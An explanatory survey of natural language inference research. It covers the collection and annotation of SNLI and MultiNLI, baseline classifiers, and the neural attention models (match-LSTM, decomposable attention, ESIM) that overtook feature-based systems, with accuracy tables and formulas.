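Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each task went as follows:

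1. The worker read one caption but did not see the photo.
2. The worker wrote a new caption that was definitely true of the photo, which became the entailment hypothesis.
3. The worker wrote one that might be true, which became the neutral hypothesis.
4. The worker wrote one that was definitely false, which became the contradiction hypothesis.

A fourth box let workers report problems, such as a source caption that read "The image didn't load". Payment averaged about $0.16 per task, or roughly five cents a pair.

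Workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind, which kept the labels balanced. They could not see the photo, so the labels depended on the text. A worker who could see that one of the dogs was brown might have written "A brown dog is running" as a definitely true caption, although nobody could infer the colour from the original caption.

SNLI workers could write whatever they liked, whereas the SICK sentences came from a fixed set of edits. The workers tended to write as little as possible, and their hypotheses average 8.3 words, compared with 14.1 for the premises. A few workers reused one sentence for many captions. The researchers revised their page of advice about ten times to discourage this repetition.

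The procedure also reversed the order of work in the RTE challenges, where annotators assembled a pair and then judged it. SNLI workers started from a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. This made collection fast and cheap, but it also left clues to the label in the wording of the hypotheses, which later researchers found by hiding the premises from their models.

### One photo

Bowman and colleagues also wanted to resolve whether two sentences concern the same event. SICK's workers had often assumed that the sentences could describe different events. Many judged that "A woman is wearing an Egyptian headdress" does not contradict "A woman is wearing an Indian headdress", because a scene could contain two women in different headdresses.

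SNLI's workers had to assume that both sentences described the same photo. Under this rule, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts one about somebody's lunch. This seems less strange when both sentences are worded as captions. In their slides, Bowman and colleagues reworded them as "Ruth Bader Ginsburg being appointed to the US Supreme Court" and "A man eating a sandwich for lunch". Nobody would expect both to describe the same photo, so "contradiction" is a reasonable label.

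The instructions for the workers who later checked the labels, which Bowman reproduces, define all three labels in terms of photos. Let P be the set of photos that the premise could describe and H the set that the hypothesis could describe. The definitions then amount to:

- entailment: P ⊆ H, so every photo that fits the premise also fits the hypothesis;
- contradiction: P ∩ H = ∅, so no photo fits both;
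- neutral: some photos that fit the premise also fit the hypothesis, and others do not.

For the premise "A kitten with spots is playing with yarn", the instructions to workers give "A cat is playing" as an entailment, a version that puts the kitten on a sofa as neutral, and "A puppy is playing with yarn" as a contradiction. A photo could show a kitten and a puppy sharing the yarn, so the contradiction label also depends on the assumption that a caption mentions the main thing in the photo. Bowman and colleagues relied on the same assumption when they reasoned that a worker who reads about a dog lying in the grass can take it to be the only dog there.

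Under these definitions, a likely but unstated detail is neutral. Some newer datasets have kept this convention. The annotation guidelines in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) tell annotators that "sounds likely" is not entailment, and say the practice comes from SNLI's use of photo captions "rather than from any written rule". However, the instructions about the kitten are close to such a rule, and are stricter than the RTE definition, which accepted whatever a reader would most likely infer.

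SNLI's annotators were more lenient than the instructions called for. They accepted that a race car driver who leaps from a burning car is escaping danger, although the photo being described could show a stunt.

The one-photo assumption causes problems when people use SNLI to train programs for other purposes. One SNLI premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose contradiction. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, point out that the pair would probably be neutral if the sentences could describe different roads. A fact-checking program compares a claim with sentences retrieved from many documents, and those sentences may not describe the same thing as the claim.

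Chen and colleagues trained T5, a pretrained language model, on SNLI and tested it on 1,143 pairs of claims and Wikipedia sentences. Only 8.4% of its "contradiction" answers were correct, and it recognised 22% of the neutral pairs. The test was deliberately hard, because it included only pairs for which another model had already answered "entailment" or "contradiction" based on a page that was probably irrelevant. Training on other NLI datasets also produced many false contradictions, but of the five datasets Chen and colleagues tried individually, T5 recognised the smallest share of neutral pairs when trained on SNLI.

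### Five votes

Bowman and colleagues sent about 57,000 of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets, to four more workers each. With the original label, this gave five votes per pair. Any label with at least three votes became the gold label.

Some of the first checkers were guessing at random, so the researchers deleted their work and restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. They also labelled one in every 250 tasks themselves and paid a $1 bonus for each answer that matched theirs, up to $5 a task.

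| Outcome of the vote | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| All five agree | 58.3% |
| Majority of three or four, including the author | 32.9% |
| Majority of three or four, against the author | 6.8% |
| No majority | 2.0% |

In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes "a happy woman in a fairy costume". Neutral had a bare majority: three people chose it, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

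The overall kappa was 0.70, but agreement varied by label, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Annotators may have agreed least on neutral because it borders on both other labels. A reader who applies the labels slightly more loosely could call a likely hypothesis entailed and an unlikely one contradicted. Bowman and colleagues attributed the disagreement to real uncertainty in everyday inference as well as careless work, and other researchers have since studied the causes in detail.

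Researchers exclude the 2% of pairs without a majority label from scoring, which removes about 200 of the 10,000 test pairs. The training set is less clean than the test set because more than 510,000 of its pairs have only the label that their author intended. If these pairs resemble the checked ones, a majority of five people would fail to confirm about one label in eleven.

### What the workers wrote

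*The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (Bowman, 2016) reported on 100 random test pairs tagged by hand. Of these, 47 required common knowledge about the world, such as knowing that a girl making a snow angel is playing in snow. In 28, the premise and hypothesis contained a pair of words related by entailment or contradiction, such as "duck" and "bird". Only one pair made a contradiction by inserting a negation.

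Illinois-LH had caught most of SICK's contradictions by looking for three negation words. Bowman found that only 1.4% of hypotheses in SNLI's test set contain a "not" or "n't" that is missing from the premise, and fewer than half of these are contradictions. Hypotheses made only by deleting words from the premise are nearly always entailments, but they make up only 2.5% of the test set. Bowman concluded that the data had no significant pattern that a program could exploit by matching up the two sentences. These checks mostly compared the hypothesis with the premise, so they could miss clues in the hypothesis alone.

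Captions narrow the kinds of inference that SNLI can test. A caption describes one moment in one place, so the pairs rarely involve tense, the order of events, or what somebody believes. They also seldom depend on the logical words that interested MacCartney and Manning. In a sample of 100 pairs, Bowman found only four that swapped one quantifier for another, such as "three" for "some", and all four involved other difficulties too.

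### The lexicalised classifier

For their first experiments, Bowman and colleagues built a lexicalised classifier with six types of feature. The examples in the table use the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the contradictory hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch".

| Type of feature | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. BLEU score, using sequences of one to four words | No sequence of two or more words matches |
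| 2. Difference in length | 7 − 7 = 0 |
| 3. Word overlap, as a count and a percentage, for all words and for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs only | "are" and "a" match, so 2 words of 7 |
| 4. Each word and each pair of neighbouring words in the hypothesis | "sitting"; "a couch" |
| 5. Cross-unigrams: a word from each sentence, with the same part of speech | "running" with "sitting" |
| 6. Cross-bigrams: two neighbouring words from each sentence, where the second words have the same part of speech | "are running" with "are sitting" |

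Types 1 to 3 are much like the features of the RTE systems and give a handful of numbers. Types 4 to 6 are lexicalised and produce a separate yes-or-no feature for every word or combination that occurs. The classifier has no parser, no WordNet and no step that aligns the sentences, so it can learn that running excludes sitting only from the labelled pairs.

With all six feature types, the classifier scored 78.2% on the test set. It scored 71.6% without the cross-bigrams and 50.4% with only types 1 to 3. Cross-bigrams probably help because they capture small pieces of structure, such as "not sleeping" or "red shirt", that single words miss.

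The same experiment gave very different results on SICK, where types 1 to 3 alone scored 69.6% and adding the word features raised the score only to 77.8%. Many of SICK's sentences were edited versions of others, so the amount of overlap was informative. Overlap was much less informative in SNLI, whose workers wrote new sentences. SICK also had too few pairs for the classifier to learn much about particular words.

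### The first networks

Bowman and colleagues compared three networks that share one design. Each turns the premise and the hypothesis into separate lists of 100 numbers, and a small classifier takes both lists as input.

```
  premise words                hypothesis words
        |                             |
  word embeddings              word embeddings
  (300 numbers each)           (300 numbers each)
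        |                             |
  reduced to 100 each          reduced to 100 each
        |                             |
  sentence encoder  <- same ->  sentence encoder
        |            weights          |
   100 numbers                   100 numbers
         \                           /
          +--- joined: 200 numbers -+
                       |
             layer of 200 units
                       |
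             layer of 200 units
                       |
             layer of 200 units
                       |
    entailment  /  neutral  /  contradiction
```

Each unit in the three layers takes a weighted sum of its inputs and squashes the result to between −1 and 1. The last step computes a score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

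The embeddings start as GloVe word vectors, which were learned from 840 billion words of text, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

The three networks differ only in the sentence encoder. The simplest adds up the embeddings of the words, so it produces the same numbers for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A plain recurrent network reads the words in order. At each word it combines the word's vector xₜ with its previous state hₜ₋₁:

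hₜ = tanh(W[xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b)

This rewrites the whole state at every step, so information from early words tends to fade. An LSTM adds a separate memory, cₜ, and three sets of "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its previous state:

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g
hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, and g is the new information from the current word. The gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, i sets how much of g to add, and o sets how much of the memory to use in the state. If f stays close to 1, the memory can keep information about the subject of a sentence until the end. After the last word, the 100 numbers in the final state represent the sentence.

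| Program | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicalised classifier, all features | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Lexicalised classifier without cross-bigrams | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Classifier without any word features | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| Summed embeddings | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| Plain recurrent network | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| LSTM | 84.8% | 77.6% |

The LSTM's deficit of 0.6 points is about 60 test pairs. Its accuracy moved by up to half a point between checks near the end of training, so Bowman and colleagues fairly called the two results equivalent. The result was still notable for a network with no hand-designed features comparing the sentences. SNLI has more than two training pairs for each of the LSTM network's weights, which number about 220,000, not counting the embeddings, according to the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*.

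The network that summed word embeddings, and so ignored word order, labelled three-quarters of the pairs correctly, which suggests that much of the test can be solved without word order. It beat the plain recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence, and scored only 2.3 points below the LSTM.

The lexicalised classifier had almost memorised its training pairs, whereas the LSTM still got 15% of them wrong. This gap was a reason to expect more from networks, and Bowman and colleagues concluded that larger ones were worth trying. The gap was partly deliberate, because they trained the networks with techniques that discourage memorising, such as dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero.

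The network's design also limited its accuracy. It had to compress the premise into 100 numbers before it had any information about the hypothesis, so details the hypothesis depended on, such as whether the dogs were running or sitting, couldn't be looked up later. Bowman and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to study how well networks represent whole sentences. The first network to beat the lexicalised classifier used attention to compare the two sentences word by word.

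### Shared mistakes

All the programs in the comparison, whether they used features or embeddings, misclassified some of the same pairs. In one pair, the premise is "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" and the hypothesis is that a soup bowl prepares a woman. In another, the premise describes a German shepherd biting a man in padded arm protection, and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog". The programs all labelled the latter an entailment. Workers usually kept the subject of the caption as the subject of their own sentence, so a program could do well by assuming that the roles had not changed.

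Other errors came from gaps in vocabulary. The programs missed the connections between "beach" and "surf" and between "sprinter" and "runner", even though both pairs of words are common in the training data. They labelled sentences about a man placing an order in a deli and a man buying a sandwich there as contradictory. They also inferred that a girl throwing sand toward the ocean can't stand the ocean, presumably because "throws" and "can't stand" tend to occur in similar contexts.

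### The learning curve

Bowman and colleagues tested how much the size of the corpus mattered by retraining the programs on smaller portions of it and plotting test accuracy against the number of training pairs. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step along it means ten times as many pairs.

The classifier without word features needs little data because it has few weights to set, but it soon stops improving. The lexicalised classifier overtakes it with only 100 training pairs. At that size, its most heavily weighted features are mostly reliable signs of entailment, such as "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis. Most photos of people playing are taken outdoors, so this association reflects the content of Flickr photos as much as the meaning of the English words. The lexicalised classifier's accuracy then climbs from near chance to 78.2% on the full training set,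 where it is still rising.

The LSTM's curve is also still rising, and slightly more steeply. Bowman and colleagues took this as a hint that the LSTM might overtake the other program with more data, but a small difference in slope at the end of two curves is weak evidence of what would happen beyond them. The curves better support their other conclusion, that both programs depended on the size of the corpus. In any case, networks took the lead without a larger corpus.

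### What the older systems scored

Bowman and colleagues also tested three configurations of a conventional RTE system, the Excitement Open Platform, on SNLI. *The Excitement Open Platform for Textual Inferences* (Magnini and Zanoli, 2014) describes the platform as a general design for textual inference in several languages, with many knowledge resources. The first configuration used edit distance, and the second used a basic trained classifier. The third added WordNet, VerbOcean (a database of relations between verbs) and features from parse trees to the classifier.

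These configurations give only two answers, so the researchers merged neutral and contradiction into "no entailment". They used versions trained separately for each dataset and took the RTE-3 scores from earlier published results.

| Two-label accuracy | SNLI | SICK | RTE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 66% | 71% | 51% |
| Edit distance | 71.9% | 65.4% | 61.9% |
| Basic classifier | 72.2% | 71.4% | 61.5% |
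| Classifier with dictionaries and parse trees | 75.0% | 78.8% | 63.6% |

On SNLI, the best configuration beat the baseline by only nine points. The lexicalised classifier did better on a harder version of the task, choosing among three labels with 78.2% accuracy. A correct answer stays correct when two of the labels are merged, so its two-label accuracy must be at least as high. With half a million pairs to learn from, features made of plain words were more useful than dictionaries and parse trees.

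Bowman and colleagues cautioned that they could test only systems that would run on so large a corpus without modification, and left a fuller comparison to future work. Their results therefore do not show that SNLI had made the best feature-based recognisers obsolete. The restriction matters because the platform's best score in the RTE-3 column is 63.6%, while Hickl and Bensley's program had scored 80.4% on the same test set. Illinois-LH is also missing, and it might have done well because it already drew on Flickr30k. The comparison sets a new network against a simple classifier and a general-purpose toolkit, without the most carefully engineered systems.

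### Moving to SICK and RTE-3

A network that had learned something general about English from SNLI should be useful on other inference tests. Bowman and colleagues tried this with their LSTM on SICK:

| Training data | Accuracy on SICK's test set |
|---|---|
| SNLI only | 46.7% |
| SICK only | 71.3% |
| SNLI, then SICK | 80.8% |

The first score is ten points lower than always answering "neutral" would give. The network labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspected subtle differences in how the two projects had presented the task. The headdress example suggests that an SNLI-trained network has learned to treat captions with incompatible details as contradictory, while SICK's annotators often allowed that two captions might describe different people.

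For the last row, they started a new network with the weights learned from SNLI and trained it further on SICK's 4,500 pairs. They kept the first adjustments small so that it would not quickly lose what it had learned. It scored 9.5 points higher than the network trained on SICK alone, which had memorised its training set completely. The gain suggests that the SNLI-trained network already represented much of the relevant meaning and mainly needed to learn SICK's labelling conventions.

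The LSTM scored 80.8% on SICK, the best result yet for a network without extra hand-built components, but Illinois-LH and the Meaning Factory still scored higher. SICK was also easy to transfer to, because its sentences, like SNLI's, describe visual scenes, in this case from photos and short videos. The same method failed on RTE-3, which has news sentences and 800 training pairs. Bowman and colleagues reported that no way of training the network gave a competitive result, and blamed the combination of an unfamiliar genre and too few examples to adapt to it.

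### MultiNLI

By early 2017, the best networks were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI, so their scores on it did little to distinguish them. In response, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a corpus of about 433,000 sentence pairs. MultiNLI kept SNLI's collection procedure but replaced the photo captions with sentences from ten genres of American English.

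The 387 workers read one sentence at a time and wrote three more: one definitely correct about "the situation or event in the line", one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. There was no longer a photo to define the scene, so the situation in the premise had to define it. The researchers wrote five versions of the instructions to suit different genres, including one for the emotional content of the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

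Only five of the genres appear in the training set. The "matched" test set has new pairs from these five genres, and the "mismatched" test set has pairs from the other five. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of ESIM, an attention network that was among the best on SNLI at the time.

| Genre | Source | Test set | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Novels and stories, 1912–2010 | matched | 73.0% |
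| Government | Reports, speeches and press releases | matched | 74.8% |
| Slate | Magazine articles on popular culture | matched | 67.9% |
| Telephone | Transcribed phone conversations | matched | 72.2% |
| Travel | Berlitz guidebooks | matched | 73.7% |
| 9/11 | The official report on the attacks | mismatched | 71.9% |
| Face-to-face | Transcribed conversations in person | mismatched | 71.2% |
| Letters | Fundraising letters | mismatched | 74.7% |
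| OUP | Non-fiction from Oxford University Press | mismatched | 71.7% |
| Verbatim | Short articles about language | mismatched | 71.9% |

The new premises average 22.3 words and include much that captions leave out. In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) tagged 1,000 development pairs and found a modal verb such as "might" or "should" in more than a quarter of them, and a verb of belief such as "think" or "doubt" in about one in eight. In one pair from Slate, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is that the speaker likes cheese too much to give up dairy. The gold label is neutral, though one annotator chose entailment.

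Annotators agreed on MultiNLI's pairs about as often as on SNLI's. All five votes matched on 58.2% of the MultiNLI pairs, and only 1.8% had no majority. Programs did much worse on MultiNLI than on SNLI. ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI but about 72% on MultiNLI, and a network that adds up word embeddings fell from 80.6% to about 65%. An individual annotator's label matches the gold label 89% of the time in both corpora. That figure somewhat overstates human accuracy, since each annotator's vote helps decide the gold label, but it suggests that MultiNLI restored a wide gap between programs and people.

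The unfamiliar genres were no harder than the familiar ones. ESIM's worst genre was Slate, which was in its training data. Nangia and colleagues saw the same pattern in a competition between five teams, whose networks had to represent each sentence separately, as in the first SNLI experiments. The best single network scored 74.5% on the matched set and 73.5% on the mismatched set, and no other entry differed by more than 0.6 points between the two. The result surprised Nangia and colleagues, who concluded that the networks had learned reasonably general representations of sentence meaning.

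That conclusion is less secure because ESIM scored 60.7% on SNLI when Williams and colleagues trained it on MultiNLI, compared with 86.7% after training on SNLI itself. SNLI's captions are simpler than most of MultiNLI's sentences, so a network that had learned sentence meaning in general should have done better. MultiNLI's mismatched test set takes its premises from new genres, but the same group of workers wrote the hypotheses under much the same instructions. SNLI differs in genre, workers and instructions. The similar scores on MultiNLI's two test sets may therefore partly reflect how its workers wrote, and not only what the networks had learned about English.

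## How did end-to-end neural networks overtake feature-based classifiers?

An end-to-end neural network first beat the lexicalised classifier on SNLI in September 2015, the same month Bowman and colleagues presented the corpus. *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2015) reported an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 78.2% for the classifier and 77.6% for Bowman and colleagues' LSTM. The new network was hardly larger than that LSTM, but it could use the premise while processing the hypothesis. Later networks raised the SNLI score to 88.6%. In 2018 BERT, a network pretrained on billions of words of ordinary text, reached 86.7% on MultiNLI. Neural networks took longer to do well on the older RTE data.

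### Conditional encoding

The first SNLI networks created a bottleneck by compressing each sentence into 100 numbers before comparing the pair. In a later thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), Rocktäschel questioned how efficiently a fixed-length list of numbers can represent an entire sentence.

The simplest of the 2015 networks uses conditional encoding, in which one LSTM reads the premise and a second LSTM reads a separator and then the hypothesis. The second LSTM starts with the memory that the first had built up by the end of the premise. A small classifier turns the second LSTM's last output into scores for the three labels.

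The second LSTM can therefore compare each word of the hypothesis with the premise as it goes. It only has to track whether the words so far follow from the premise, conflict with it or are unrelated to it, rather than summarise the whole hypothesis. The premise, however, still has to fit into a single memory.

Conditional encoding scored 80.9%, already 2.7 points better than the lexicalised classifier and 3.3 points better than the earlier LSTM. Extra size does not explain the gain, because a version that used a single set of LSTM weights for both sentences also scored 80.9% with about 111,000 weights, half as many as the earlier LSTM.

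The word embeddings are a more plausible alternative explanation. Bowman and colleagues started from GloVe embeddings and adjusted them during training, whereas Rocktäschel and colleagues used word2vec embeddings and kept them fixed. If "dogs" occurs in the training pairs and "puppies" does not, adjusting the embeddings will move "dogs" but not "puppies", so what the network learns about "dogs" may no longer apply to "puppies". Fixed embeddings avoid this problem. The earlier LSTM was about seven points less accurate on the test set than on the training set, while the gap for the new network was less than three points. Rocktäschel and colleagues suspected that adjusting the embeddings was one reason for the larger gap. They did not test separate encoding with fixed embeddings, so we can't tell how much of the 3.3-point gain came from conditional encoding.

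### Attention from the last state

An LSTM outputs a list of numbers after every word. Conditional encoding discards the outputs for the premise and passes on only the final memory, while the attention network keeps those outputs. After the second LSTM reads the hypothesis, the network gives each stored output a weight, adds up the weighted outputs to summarise the premise, and combines this summary with the last output for the hypothesis. The attention network scored 82.3%.

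This eases the bottleneck because the memory only has to hold enough information for the network to work out which stored outputs are relevant, instead of the whole meaning of the premise.

Rocktäschel and colleagues plotted the attention weights for a few sentence pairs. In one pair, the hypothesis gave the wrong colour for a coat, and the network put its weight on "pink", the coat's colour in the premise, rather than on "yellow", the colour of a toy. With longer premises, the weights were often spread fairly evenly over the sentence, which suggests that a single set of weights is not enough when the label depends on several words.

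### Word-by-word attention

Word-by-word attention calculates a new set of weights for each word of the hypothesis. Let yᵢ be the stored output for word i of the premise, hₜ the second LSTM's output at word t of the hypothesis, and rₜ₋₁ the running summary of the premise after the previous hypothesis word. Each of these is a list of 100 numbers. The network calculates:

mᵢₜ = tanh(A yᵢ + B hₜ + C rₜ₋₁)
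eᵢₜ = w · mᵢₜ
αᵢₜ = exp(eᵢₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼₜ)
rₜ = Σᵢ αᵢₜ yᵢ + tanh(D rₜ₋₁)

A, B, C and D are 100-by-100 tables of numbers set by training, and w is a list of 100 more. The first line combines the premise word, the hypothesis word and the running summary into a list mᵢₜ, with tanh squashing each number to between −1 and 1. The second line multiplies each number in this list by the matching number in w and adds up the results to give a relevance score, eᵢₜ. The third line is a softmax, where the sum over j covers all the premise words. It turns the scores into positive attention weights αᵢₜ that add up to 1 across the premise. The fourth line updates the running summary, using the tanh term to carry over information from earlier hypothesis words.

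Suppose the network has reached "sitting" in the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch". The example below uses three premise words, two-number outputs and invented scores to keep the arithmetic short.

| Premise word | Score e | exp(e) | Weight α | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| running | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| field | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

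The values of exp(e) add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the outputs is about (0.33, 0.91), which is closest to the output for "running", the word that conflicts with "sitting". The network adds the carried-over term to get rₜ, then moves on to "on". After the last hypothesis word, N, it combines the final summary with the final output:

h* = tanh(P r_N + Q h_N)

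P and Q are two more tables of trained numbers, and the classifier calculates the label scores from h*.

In the pairs that Rocktäschel and colleagues plotted, the attention weights linked "trashcan" with "garbage can", "kids" with both "boy" and "girl", and "outside" with "snow". When the two sentences had nothing in common, the weights fell on function words, which carry little meaning. The researchers picked these examples by hand from ten random pairs for each network, so they show what the network can do, but not how often it does it. The researchers also warned against reading the weights as an explanation of the answer, because h_N reaches the classifier without passing through the attention step.

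### Which differences count?

| Program | Weights, excluding embeddings | SNLI test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicalised classifier | – | 78.2% |
| Earlier LSTM, each sentence encoded alone | 221,000 | 77.6% |
| Conditional encoding | 252,000 | 80.9% |
| Attention from the last state | 242,000 | 82.3% |
| Word-by-word attention | 252,000 | 83.5% |
| Word-by-word attention, two-way | 252,000 | 83.2% |

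The two-way version runs the same network a second time with the premise and hypothesis swapped and gives the classifier both results, but it did no better. Rocktäschel and colleagues suspected the reason was that entailment runs in only one direction, so the same weights had to serve two different purposes.

SNLI has 9,824 test pairs once the pairs without a majority label are removed. For a program that is about 82% accurate, the standard error from the choice of test pairs is:

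√(0.82 × 0.18 / 9,824) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points

If two programs made their errors independently, the standard error of the gap between them would be √2 times that of a single program's score, or about 0.55 points. Two standard errors would then be about 1.1 points. This threshold is cautious because the programs answer the same pairs, and pairs that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the gap.

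By this standard, conditional encoding clearly beat both earlier programs. The 1.4 points gained from attention just pass the threshold. Adding attention is a fairer test of a single idea than the move to conditional encoding, because the embeddings and the number of weights stay nearly the same and the main change is access to the stored outputs. But a version of conditional encoding with shared weights and longer lists scored 81.4%, which cuts attention's lead to 0.9 points. Word-by-word attention, which calculates new attention weights for each hypothesis word, gained a further 1.2 points, which also just passes. The two-way version lost 0.3 points, which is well below the threshold.

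Sampling error reflects only which pairs are in the test set, but results also depend on details of the training. Wang and Jiang (2015), in *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, rebuilt the word-by-word network and got 82.6%, 0.9 points less than the original. This was not an exact repetition, because they had changed the embeddings and a few other things. At that score, the network is only 0.3 points ahead of the original result for simpler attention, though still 4.4 points ahead of the lexicalised classifier.

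### Match-LSTM

Wang and Jiang rebuilt the network to compare it with their own, the match-LSTM. They thought word-by-word attention compared the sentences too late. It finds the relevant part of the premise for each hypothesis word, but then blends these parts into one summary of the premise, which it combines with the hypothesis only at the end. In one of their examples, the premise is "A dog jumping for a Frisbee in the snow" and the hypothesis is about a cat washing its face. The mismatch between "dog" and "cat" is strong evidence of a contradiction, but the network could dilute it while processing later hypothesis words such as "whiskers" and "paw".

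The match-LSTM compares the premise with the hypothesis at every hypothesis word. It joins the attention-weighted part of the premise to the output for the current hypothesis word, then feeds the result into a third LSTM. This LSTM's gates can preserve an important mismatch until the end, and its last state alone determines the label. Wang and Jiang also added an empty word to the premise so that hypothesis words with no counterpart could align with it.

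With 150-dimensional vectors, the match-LSTM scored 85.7% and the rebuilt word-by-word network scored 82.6% under the same settings. This 3.1-point gap is much better evidence than a comparison of scores from different research groups. With 300-dimensional vectors, the match-LSTM scored 86.1%.

Wang and Jiang then examined the forget gates, which control how much of the old memory the LSTM keeps. The average gate value was 0.45 for entailments, 0.51 for neutral pairs and 0.54 for contradictions. They concluded that the network keeps mismatches in memory, discards good matches, and tends to predict entailment if no mismatch remains. The averages fit this account, but the values vary more within each category than the averages differ between categories, so the account describes only a tendency.

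Wang and Jiang's larger network still gave 1,367 wrong answers, and in 83% of them either the gold label or the network's answer was neutral. The network rarely confused entailment with contradiction. SNLI's annotators had also agreed least on neutral pairs.

### Decomposable attention

The networks so far all read the words of each sentence in order. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, suspected that much of this work was unnecessary. In one of their premises, Bob is in his room and cannot sleep because there is thunder and lightning outside. It's hard to compress all of this into a short list of numbers, but a program can recognise that it entails "Bob is awake" just by matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake". It can recognise that the premise contradicts "It is sunny outside" by matching "thunder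 and lightning" with "sunny".

The network has three steps. Let aᵢ be the embedding of word i in the premise and bⱼ the embedding of word j in the hypothesis. F, G and H are small networks trained together.

1. **Attend.** The network scores every pair of words, eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ). For each premise word, a softmax over the hypothesis turns these scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the hypothesis embeddings gives uᵢ, the part of the hypothesis that best corresponds to that word. The network calculates vⱼ, the part of the premise that corresponds to hypothesis word j, in the same way.
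2. **Compare.** It compares each word with its counterpart, which gives G(aᵢ, uᵢ) for the premise words and G(bⱼ, vⱼ) for the hypothesis words.
3. **Aggregate.** It adds up the comparisons for each sentence, and H turns the two sums into scores for the labels.

None of these steps uses word order, so shuffling the words of either sentence would not change the answer. The network still scored 86.3%, the same as the best LSTM network it was compared with, using 382,000 weights instead of 3.4 million. A second version, which first combines each word with information about the other words in its sentence and their approximate distance from it, scored 86.8%.

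The attend step does the same job as the alignment step in older RTE systems, and Parikh and colleagues cite Hickl and Bensley's 2007 program as one of their influences. Hickl and Bensley had marked the correct word pairings by hand in 800 sentence pairs, whereas Parikh and colleagues' network learned its pairings from the entailment labels alone.

Bowman and colleagues' simplest network, which added up the word embeddings of each sentence, also ignored word order and scored 75.3%. The two networks differ in other ways too, but the 11-point gap suggests that comparing words before adding them up accounts for much of the new networks' improvement. Parikh and colleagues likewise concluded that, "at least for this task", comparing pairs of words matters more than representing whole sentences. This result partly reflects the design of SNLI, since a network that ignores word order could not score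 so well on a test where the order often changed the answer.

It did fail on pairs where order mattered. For a premise about horses pulling a carriage with people and a dog in it, both versions accepted the hypothesis "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog." The match-LSTM and another network that read the words in order both rejected it. But all four networks accepted "A band watches the fans play" when the fans were watching the band in the premise. All four also accepted that a woman has her eyes open when she closes them in the premise, and that three women are at a bar when there are two in the premise.

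### ESIM

*Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) kept the three steps but took word order into account again. Its network, ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model), starts with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence forwards and backwards so that the output for a word reflects the words on either side. The network then aligns these outputs instead of bare embeddings.

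For each word, it then joins four lists: the word's own output ā, the matching part of the other sentence ã, the difference ā − ã, and the product ā ⊙ ã. Chen and colleagues expected the difference and product to make relations such as contradiction easier to detect. A second bidirectional LSTM processes the joined lists in order. The network takes the average and the maximum of this LSTM's outputs over each sentence and passes them to a classifier.

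ESIM scored 88.0%. Chen and colleagues removed or replaced its parts one at a time:

| Version of ESIM | SNLI test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% |
| Simpler network in place of the second LSTM | 87.3% |
| No attention from premise words to the hypothesis | 87.2% |
| Sum in place of average and maximum | 87.1% |
| No difference or product | 87.0% |
| No attention from hypothesis words to the premise | 86.5% |
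| Simpler network in place of the first LSTM | 86.3% |

Without the first LSTM, ESIM did no better than decomposable attention, so encoding the words in context added about 1.7 points. Attention from the hypothesis to the premise mattered more than attention in the other direction. This makes sense because every part of an entailed hypothesis needs support, while much of the premise may be irrelevant.

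Chen and colleagues also tested whether a parser could still help. They trained a second network that combines words by following the sentence's parse tree, then averaged its predictions with ESIM's. This combination scored 88.6%. Averaging two different networks often helps even when neither uses a parser, so they repeated the test with trees that simply joined neighbouring words. That combination scored 88.2%, which suggests the parse trees added about 0.4 points. The parser-based network took 40 hours to train, compared with six for ESIM.

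Their results also allow a more exact estimate of sampling error. On its own, the parse-tree network scored 87.8%, and at least one of the two networks was right on 91.7% of the pairs. ESIM alone was therefore right on 3.9% of pairs, and the parse-tree network alone on 3.7%. Only these 7.6% of pairs affect the gap, so its standard error is about √(0.076 / 9,824), or 0.28 points, which is larger than the actual gap of 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that ESIM differs significantly from every variant they tested, including this one, a claim that is hard to reconcile with their own figures.

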